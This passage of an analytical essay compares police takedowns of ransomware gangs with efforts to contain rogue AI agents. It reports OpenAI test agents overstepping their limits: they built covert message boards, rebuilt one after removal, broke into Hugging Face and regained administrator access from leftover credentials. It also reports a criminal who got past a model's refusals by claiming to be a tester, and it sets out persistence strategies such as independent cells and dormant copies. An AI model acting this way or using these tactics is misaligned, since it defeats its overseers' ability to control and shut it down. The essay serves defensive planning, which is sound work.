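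A few days earlier, OpenAI had accidentally run a better test of how agents respond to disruption. Since May, agents in its training and testing had been leaving each other notes on an internal service that supplied them with software. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents doing this, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents later overloaded the service, and it failed on 4 July.

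OpenAI then took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the paths they had misused. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also cleared the message board and believed it had fixed the problem. Testing resumed on 7 July, and on the evening of 8 July one agent used a different method to set up a new message board on the same service. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found it and sent over a thousand messages.

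Defenders had removed the agents' means of communication, but agents had a new one about a day after testing resumed. That was faster than any botnet recovery discussed earlier, except for TrickBot's restored settings and the quickest DDoS-for-hire sites. It is also the clearest case here of agents replacing a channel that people had deliberately closed.

But OpenAI's staff had made this easy for them by restarting the tests and giving the new agents access to the same service. The people in charge of security had not understood how important the message board was, so they repaired the damaged service without trying to stop the agents from communicating. The case therefore shows little about how well takedowns work, just as police would learn little about seizures if they took a botnet's servers and then gave the operators new ones.

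The new board may also have been a product of training. OpenAI notes that the research model behind it had been trained while the earlier boards existed. The model may have learned then that other agents could leave useful messages on the service, and later agents looked for a way to leave them again. If so, the adaptation happened partly between versions of the model, without an operator studying the setback. Agents in the new tests still had to work out the second method, because OpenAI had blocked the first.

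### How OpenAI shut the agents down

OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model was involved. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents in its systems. While investigating the alert the next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

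The agents had meanwhile found new ways to gain control of OpenAI's internal systems. In one test on 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. No hidden program had to keep running in the meantime. Stopping every running agent may therefore not be enough if later agents can find the notes and stolen keys left behind.

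OpenAI's shutdown took several days. On 20 July, it removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages, and blocked the hacking test. It reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the main model altogether. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

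These measures worked because OpenAI controlled the model, the computers it ran on and the tests that kept starting new agents. The company didn't need a court order or help from foreign police, but it first had to learn that the agents were its own. OpenAI could not have done the same to the experimental worm, which can run its own model on captured machines.

### A botnet server moved in six minutes

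In the third case, a criminal decided when to move a botnet and an AI tool did the technical work. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, from a research team at Trend Micro, draws on 200 session logs from March and April 2026. The logs belonged to a Russian-speaking criminal known as "bandcampro", who ran a botnet of eight computers at a dental clinic by typing requests to Gemini CLI, a Google tool that lets a model write code and run commands.

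Firewalls and antivirus programs had begun to block the connections between the infected computers and the criminal's server. On 23 March the criminal had the AI tool write a plain-language guide to the old system, then told it to study the guide for the move. The logs give the times:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:42 | The criminal gives the instruction |
| 12:48 | The new server is running |
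| 14:20 | The criminal returns from a break and learns that no infected computers have connected |
| 15:12 | The AI tool finds that traffic is still going to both servers and asks the criminal to turn the old one off |
| 15:22 | The criminal does so, and all the infected computers reconnect |

The six minutes cover only setting up the server. The botnet was not working again until two hours and 40 minutes after the instruction, though the criminal was away for about an hour and a half of that. TrendAI puts the later repair at ten minutes, which includes the time from finding the cause to seeing the computers reconnect, but not the 52 minutes spent finding the cause.

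Even at the longer figure, this was faster than most of the recoveries from police action described earlier. It was also easier, because the infected computers could still find the new server. Their traffic was being shared between the old server and the new one, so both were apparently behind the same address at Cloudflare, a company that relays web traffic, and the criminal still controlled that address. After a police seizure, the criminal might have lost both the server and the address. The AI tool could have built a new server just as quickly, but the computers at the clinic would have had no way to reach it, so the criminal could not have controlled them.

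The server changed, and so did the way infected computers connected to it. The tool also fixed errors during the move without help. But the computers still checked for commands every five seconds, and their requests still included the names of the machine and its user. TrendAI recommends watching for such behaviour because the tool could change file names and web addresses on request. It also advises defenders to add network blocking after a server is removed and to watch for attempts to reconnect.

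### How much the human contributed

TrendAI reports that the criminal wrote 11% of the text in the logs and the AI tool wrote the rest. It estimates that the tool did all the coding and about 90% of the troubleshooting. The tool made 59 unrequested suggestions during the session in which the server moved.

The share of text is a poor measure of who was in control. The criminal decided to move the botnet, started the process and turned off the old server when told that it was in the way. A few words such as "study the C2 migration" could set off a lot of work, but the tool would have done nothing without them. It did not notice on its own that security products were blocking the old connections, and nobody checked on the infected computers during the break. An agent that monitored its own botnet could remove those delays.

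The tool also depended on Google. The criminal had persuaded the tool to help by claiming to be an authorised security tester, but this did not always work. The tool refused to build a program that would spread by itself through a network, and the criminal found no way around the refusal and gave up on the idea. Someone with an open-weight model could have tried to train the refusals away.

The files that described the whole operation came to about five kilobytes, or four printed pages. TrendAI argues that this makes the servers disposable, since another AI session could rebuild everything from the files. An experienced programmer could have written a script to do much the same, and operators of DDoS-for-hire sites recovered within hours without AI. The tool's advantage was that it could deal with problems the guide did not cover, without its owner needing to understand them.

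This case is therefore a faster version of the contest police already know. The operator adapted between versions of the botnet, using an AI tool instead of a team of engineers. The program on the infected computers was ordinary fixed code.

### What a test against a takedown would involve

The worm and the agents at Hugging Face both adapted during an attack. They met obstacles that nobody had described to them in advance and got around some within minutes or hours. The worm used a model that fits on one GPU, so this ability is not limited to the largest companies' systems.

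But none of the three cases tested a prepared takedown against an agent that was determined to persist. The worm's instructions were to spread, and its victims did not respond. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and most had stopped before Hugging Face closed their access. The botnet's owner was avoiding firewalls, and no police force had acted against the server. OpenAI's clean-up in early July came closest to such a test, but its staff did not treat the agents as opponents and soon gave them another chance.

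A fairer test is possible, since Guan and colleagues plan to release the network on which they tested their worm. Researchers could let an agent spread for three days, instructed to keep its hold on the network, while a second team watched it and prepared. Within a few minutes, the defenders would then isolate the machines running the model, block the known channels and replace the stolen passwords. The share of machines the agent still controlled a day later would directly measure how much its adaptability helped it survive. Repeating the test with a different step left out each time would show which mattered most.

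The result would depend heavily on how much the defenders could learn beforehand. They could run the same model to see how it tends to behave, but the worm's ability to rewrite its code and look up new flaws would limit how far they could trust those tests. They would also need to watch the agent without alerting it. None of the agents in these cases had reason to look for people preparing against them, and an agent that did might act before the defenders were ready.

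## Which pressures on a ransomware gang would work on an AI agent

Until someone tests a prepared takedown against an AI agent, a reasonable substitute is to ask what each police pressure on ransomware gangs relies on. Meurs and colleagues sort these pressures using a theory from criminology in which offenders weigh risk and effort against reward. Arrests and sanctions raise the risk. Freezing cryptocurrency and releasing decryptors reduce the reward, and taking down a server increases the effort.

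Pressures that take away something the attacker needs would also work fairly well on an AI agent, but those that frighten or discourage people mostly would not, unless there are people behind the agent.

### Who controls the model

Which pressures would work depends largely on where the agent's model runs. A company can cut off an agent that uses a model the company hosts, but not one that runs an open-weight model on hardware the agent has rented, bought or hijacked.

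Whether the agent has an owner also matters. Police can arrest a criminal who sends out an agent to steal money, but a rogue agent, which operates outside anyone's control, has no owner to arrest.

| Pressure | What it relies on in a gang | Agent using a company's model | Agent running its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest and sanctions | Members who fear prison | Works only on an owner or human helpers | Works only on an owner or human helpers |
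| Loss of reputation | Affiliates and victims who trust the name | Weak, unless the agent sells something | Weak, unless the agent sells something |
| Blocked payments | Members who expect to be paid | Strong if the agent pays for its model | Limits growth, but hijacked hardware is free |
| Loss of hosting | Servers that take time to replace | Strong, once the company recognises the agent | Depends on finding the hardware |
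| Revoked accounts and credentials | Stolen passwords that still work | Strong | Strong inside a victim's network |
| Patching and network separation | Victims with known weaknesses | Strong where organisations do it | Strong where organisations do it |

### Arrest, sanctions and reputation

An arrest removes someone's skills from a gang and may frighten the other members. Meurs and colleagues interviewed 13 experts, of whom six thought arrests had a significant effect, four said the effect depended on the arrested person's role, and three saw no effect or did not know. In June 2021 police arrested six people who had allegedly laundered money for the Clop gang. Clop had listed 66 victims by then and went on to list 464 more.

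Shutting down one copy of an agent does even less damage than arresting a gang's money launderer, because every other copy has the same skills. Sanctions would not deter an agent, but they also bind banks, cloud companies and victims, so a government could use them to forbid companies to sell computing power to a rogue agent or to pay it. The companies would have to recognise the agent first, and Evil Corp got around sanctions by using other gangs' names.

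Police can also attack a gang's reputation, because a gang needs affiliates who trust it. They did this to LockBit in Operation Cronos in February 2024. Dark Reading's *How Law Enforcement's Ransomware Strategies Are Evolving* reports that police also seized 34 servers and froze 200 cryptocurrency accounts in the operation. SC Media reports that the number of victims listed by a rival gang, Qilin, almost doubled that month.

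An agent can copy itself instead of recruiting affiliates, so it doesn't need a reputation among other criminals. It would need a good reputation only for crimes in which the victim has to believe a promise, such as selling decryption keys, and it could steal money or computing power instead.

Copies of an agent may have to trust each other's messages, however. The agents that attacked Hugging Face relied on notes and files that other agents had left for them. Defenders who found where such messages were left could add false instructions, much as police used LockBit's own site against the gang. The copies could protect themselves by signing their messages, as Conficker's author did. But only Conficker's author gave orders, so only the author needed the private key. If every copy can give orders, every copy needs a key, and defenders who captured a copy could use its key to sign false messages.

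### Blocked payments

A gang that can't collect or spend its ransoms will eventually lose its members, but freezing one payment rarely does enough damage to cause this. After Clop attacked Maastricht University, authorities seized some of the gang's cryptocurrency and refunded the ransom, yet Clop continued to operate.

An agent pays no wages and can run on a hijacked computer for nothing. Blocking its payments would limit how much computing power it could rent, but would not make it give up. If a machine that can run a large model costs $20 an hour, renting fifty for a year would cost about $8.8 million, or eight to nine times the average ransom Coveware reported for the third quarter of 2026. Running a small model on a single chip at $2 an hour would cost about $17,500 a year, which one modest theft could cover.

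The agent would also have to pay the seller. Banks and the large cloud companies check their customers' identities, which makes this hard for an agent without documents or human helpers. But anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet without identification, and some smaller sellers of computing power accept cryptocurrency and do little to check who their customers are. Governments could require those sellers to check identities too. This would probably make large purchases much harder, but the agent could still buy small amounts in countries that did not enforce the rule.

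### Hosting, accounts and credentials

When an agent uses a company's model, the company can stop every copy at once without seizing anything, if it recognises them. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to learn that the agents were its own. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that an AI monitor now alerts OpenAI staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

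The 30-minute rule helps only if the monitor raises an alarm. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks in all ten trials and missed 20 in all ten. These attacks were specially designed, so the results don't give a detection rate for ordinary misbehaviour, but they give little reason to assume that a company would notice a careful agent.

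An agent that loses its account might open another, use a stolen key or switch to a different company's model, so AI companies would need to warn each other quickly. It might also fall back on an open-weight model, which would leave it less capable but still running.

Defenders have to find the hardware when an agent has its own model. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that a rogue AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. An agent that only breaks into computers would still need chips, electricity and a network connection, but it could manage without factories or robots for a long time because people would maintain the machines it had hijacked.

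Governments might therefore try to control the chips. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. Versions of the technology exist, but someone determined could probably get around them. The countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to require the technology. Chips already in use would presumably keep working without a licence.

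Revoking stolen passwords and keys works equally well on gangs and agents, because the server then rejects them no matter who uses them. MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, sells Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an agent needs. An operator can stop a single request or, in an emergency, everything on a company's account. This should help a company stop its own agents, but it can't block credentials that an outside agent has stolen from somebody else.

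### Defences that do not require predictable code

MalwareTech argues that very fast automated attacks are not new and that well-known precautions work against them. In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. No human team could have reacted in that time, but machines with the relevant patch were safe.

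The essay's main example is the theft of password data from a computer's memory. Credential Guard, a Windows feature, keeps this data in a separate compartment that an intruder can't reach. LAPS, another Windows feature, gives every machine a different local administrator password, so a password stolen from one machine doesn't work on the rest. Organisations can also stop most office computers from connecting to each other, since they rarely need to. None of these measures requires the defender to predict what the attacker will do.

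Some responses can also work regardless of what the attacker plans. Security software can disconnect a computer and lock its user's account as soon as it detects an attempt to steal passwords. MalwareTech recommends doing this automatically, because these alerts are rarely false and an organisation can easily reconnect a computer afterwards. Many organisations instead pass the alert between several teams, which can take days. Using AI to analyse the alert instantly doesn't help if intruders need 29 minutes on average to reach a second machine and the organisation needs 30 to remove them.

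MalwareTech argues that AI attackers are still limited, citing a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model took over an entire simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The network had no security software or defenders. MalwareTech estimates the cost at $8,000 to $42,000 per success and thinks a criminal could easily hire several people for that much.

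That evidence is already out of date, because newer models have overtaken the one tested. Even that model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and its success rate was still rising when it reached the spending limit. The experimental worm took over about 70% of an undefended network using a model that fits on one chip. The case for the precautions doesn't depend on AI attackers being weak, because even a skilled intruder can't steal a password from a machine that doesn't store it.

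*Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, extends this reasoning to an AI far more intelligent than people, which would still be subject to the limits of computation and physics. Trying a trillion keys a second, for example, it would need about 10¹⁹ years to try every possible 128-bit encryption key. It would instead have to find a flaw in the encryption method, steal the key or talk someone into revealing it. Gruetzemacher, who builds on this work, explains that the aim is to leave the AI with only methods that carry a serious risk of failure or discovery.

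These defences protect only the organisations that use them. MalwareTech accepts that human intruders still beat many organisations, often because those organisations neglect the basics. An agent trying to survive doesn't have to break into a well-run company, because it can look for badly protected machines anywhere in the world. Good security leaves the agent fewer places to go, but somebody still has to remove it from those badly protected machines.

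### Separate cells and shared habits

In some ways, an AI agent would be harder to stop than a ransomware gang. A gang's members need sleep, and training a replacement takes years. An agent can work on many networks at once, respond to a setback within minutes and produce a fully skilled copy as fast as it can transfer the files. If it notices signs of a shutdown, it might copy itself to as many machines as possible, or leave inactive copies that start up months later.

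People who expect rogue agents to be hard to eliminate also argue that an agent could divide itself into dozens or hundreds of cells, each with its own hardware, money and security practices. One cell might rent chips from a small cloud company, another might pay people to buy gaming computers, and a third might pose as a start-up. Investigators who found one cell would learn little about the others. Insurgent groups and hacking networks have often survived large efforts to destroy them, and this plan would require only about human-level skill. The argument doesn't imply that the agent could match an AI company's computing power or take over the world.

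The usual reply is that an agent in this position would spend much of its effort hiding, and the more active it was, the more traces it would leave. It would also fall behind the AI companies, which could use far more computing power to improve both their models and the world's defences. Both sides expect that defenders could keep the agent small, and they disagree mainly about whether defenders could get rid of it completely.

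The chance of finding every cell depends on whether the cells are independent. Suppose there are 100 cells and defenders have a 95% chance of finding each one. If finding one cell reveals nothing about the others, the chance of finding all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If there is also a 30% chance that all the cells share a habit that gives them away, the chance of finding every cell rises to about 30%. A shared habit would help defenders far more than getting modestly better at finding each cell separately.

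Copies of one model probably share habits. The hundreds of agents at Hugging Face, for example, shared a message format and an encoding key. An agent could give each cell different tools and instructions, but the same model might still make the same mistakes in all of them. Using several different models would help the agent, provided each was good enough. Cells that never communicated would be the hardest to link to one another, but they could not warn each other about a raid or share a new method.

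Gangs also have advantages over an agent. Most malware runs on almost any computer, whereas a large open-weight model can take up hundreds of gigabytes and needs several expensive chips. This advantage is shrinking, because small models that run on a gaming computer keep matching what large ones could do about a year earlier.

Government protection may last longer for a ransomware gang than for an AI agent. Many gang leaders live in Russia, which rarely acts against them, but no government has an obvious reason to shelter an agent that obeys nobody. A government might still tolerate an agent that attacked only its rivals, or fail to check who was renting chips on its territory.

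Gangs can call on accomplices with years of experience, but an agent that needed people to install hardware, pass identity checks or launder money would have to hire strangers. They might steal the hardware, blackmail the agent by threatening to switch it off, or go to the police. Police could also arrest these helpers, so each one restores some of the leverage investigators lose when there is no gang.

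To survive without an owner, an agent would have to keep its hardware running, coordinate its copies, obtain money and chips, avoid detection and keep up with improving defences. Failure at any of these could end it, so the first rogue agents may not last long. An agent with a criminal owner could survive with fewer skills, because the owner could do the tasks that were difficult for the agent.

### Planning for an emergency

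*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, ran to study how governments might respond to a rogue AI. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first nobody knew who was responsible. Participants found that they could not choose a response until they knew. If China had attacked, they wanted to mobilise against it, but if a rogue agent had attacked, they would urgently need China's help to lock down networks.

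The participants therefore looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered. They also concluded that the government had neither a good way nor a plan to shut down only the affected systems. These exercises can't show how an actual agent would behave, since RAND's researchers wrote its part, but they are useful evidence of what officials would lack.

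*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) identified a related gap in AI companies' safety frameworks, which had no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The researchers warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it, and they recommend that companies practise their procedures in advance. The 30-minute rule now fills part of this gap, but only at OpenAI.

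*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers the worst case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world and threatens humanity. It examines three last resorts that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings might protect much of the equipment inside them, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

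Shutting down the internet looks less drastic but might not work. Vermeer thinks the most practical target is the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them based in the United States, and most lookups would probably fail within about a day of a shutdown. But a capable AI could store the numerical addresses and use them directly. Even a successful shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading and coordinating, and people would then have to remove it without the internet.

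The remaining option is to release another AI to hunt down the rogue one or use up the computing power it needs. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find hardware wherever it could. But the restrictions that kept the hunter under human control might make it lose, and without those restrictions it could become a second rogue AI.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, so governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries before a crisis. This is a convincing case against relying on last resorts, but it doesn't show that a smaller outbreak would be unstoppable. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as separating networks, and Vermeer considers cutting power to a data centre a better option when defenders know where the AI is running. Defenders therefore have a strong reason to act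 while the agent is still on few enough machines for them to find.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI, which stops it from spreading, from neutralising it, because dormant copies could start up again as soon as the restrictions end. Something similar happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when new agents regained administrator access using material that earlier ones had left behind. Defenders may therefore have to keep expensive restrictions in place while they search for what remains, and they may never be sure they have found everything.

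### Acting often and unpredictably

Meurs and colleagues advise police to take frequent small actions instead of occasional large ones, and to vary the type of action at random so that gangs can't adapt to a pattern. The preference for small actions is untested, because their data did not compare them with large ones. For a doctorate, Meurs spent four years embedded with Dutch police cyber teams. According to Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student*, this research found that police disrupted about half of the groups they targeted and that the survivors usually chose fewer and less prominent victims. That supports intervening, but it doesn't show that small actions work better than large ones.

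The advice may nevertheless suit AI agents better than gangs, because it requires defenders to know less in advance. A single large operation needs a complete and current map to reach nearly every copy and channel at once, while a small action needs only one good lead. Suppose an agent's servers last one day on average. The formula that showed a month-old map of such servers to be worthless also shows that defenders who act within two hours of finding a server have about a 92% chance that the agent is still using it.

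Defenders who act often can also succeed even if they miss some copies each time. Suppose an agent has 1,000 copies and doubles their number every five days. A single operation that removes 99% of them leaves ten, and the agent is back to 1,000 in about 33 days. If defenders instead remove 60% of the copies after each doubling, each round ends with 80% of the copies it started with. After 20 rounds, or 100 days, about 12 copies remain.

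More generally, if the number of copies multiplies by m between one action and the next, defenders have to remove more than this share of them each time:

1 − 1/m

If the agent doubles between defenders' actions (m = 2), they have to remove more than half of its copies each time. If it doubled every day and defenders still acted every five days, m would be 32 and they would have to remove more than 97%. How often defenders need to act therefore depends on how fast the agent spreads. For the experimental worm, which took about five days to reach half of a small network, acting weekly might be enough. Against something as fast as SQL Slammer, people could never act often enough, and only automatic defences and patches would help.

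The calculation also assumes that the agent learns nothing from its losses. If it works out how defenders are finding its copies and the share they remove falls from 60% to 45%, the number of copies grows by 10% each round instead of shrinking. This is the best reason for defenders to vary their methods. They might revoke stolen keys one week, shut down rented servers three days later and then plant false messages. An agent that knew which was coming could prepare for it, but preparing for all of them at once would use up computing power and slow its growth.

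Unpredictability also works by frightening people. One police officer told Meurs and colleagues that not knowing what the police know deters criminals. An AI agent may not be deterred this way, so this part of the benefit could disappear.

Meurs and colleagues leave the costs of different interventions to future research, but frequent action could be expensive, partly because of the legal work. A prosecutor they interviewed explained that the law does not explicitly describe takedowns, so prosecutors have to examine each server and decide whether the action is proportionate. If that takes months, defenders can't act every five days. Courts could give defenders standing permission to remove new servers as they appear, but the courts would then have less chance to catch mistakes.

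The risk of a mistake would also grow with each action. If each action had a 2% chance of cutting off an innocent hospital or business, the chance of at least one such mistake in 50 actions would be about 64%. Defenders could reduce the harm by taking steps they can quickly reverse, such as suspending an account instead of wiping a machine.

Each action also reveals some of what the defenders know. If police had shut down the first Emotet server they entered, they might never have reached the rest. Secrecy is worth more when the target is stable and defenders are still learning how it is laid out. But if an agent doubled its number of copies every five days, defenders who watched quietly for a month would then have 64 times as many to remove.

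The last few copies would probably be the hardest to find, because every earlier method would have missed them. Frequent action might then keep the number of copies low for years without eliminating the agent. Defenders would have to keep funding the effort, and some might stop, as several national registries did with Conficker's domain names.
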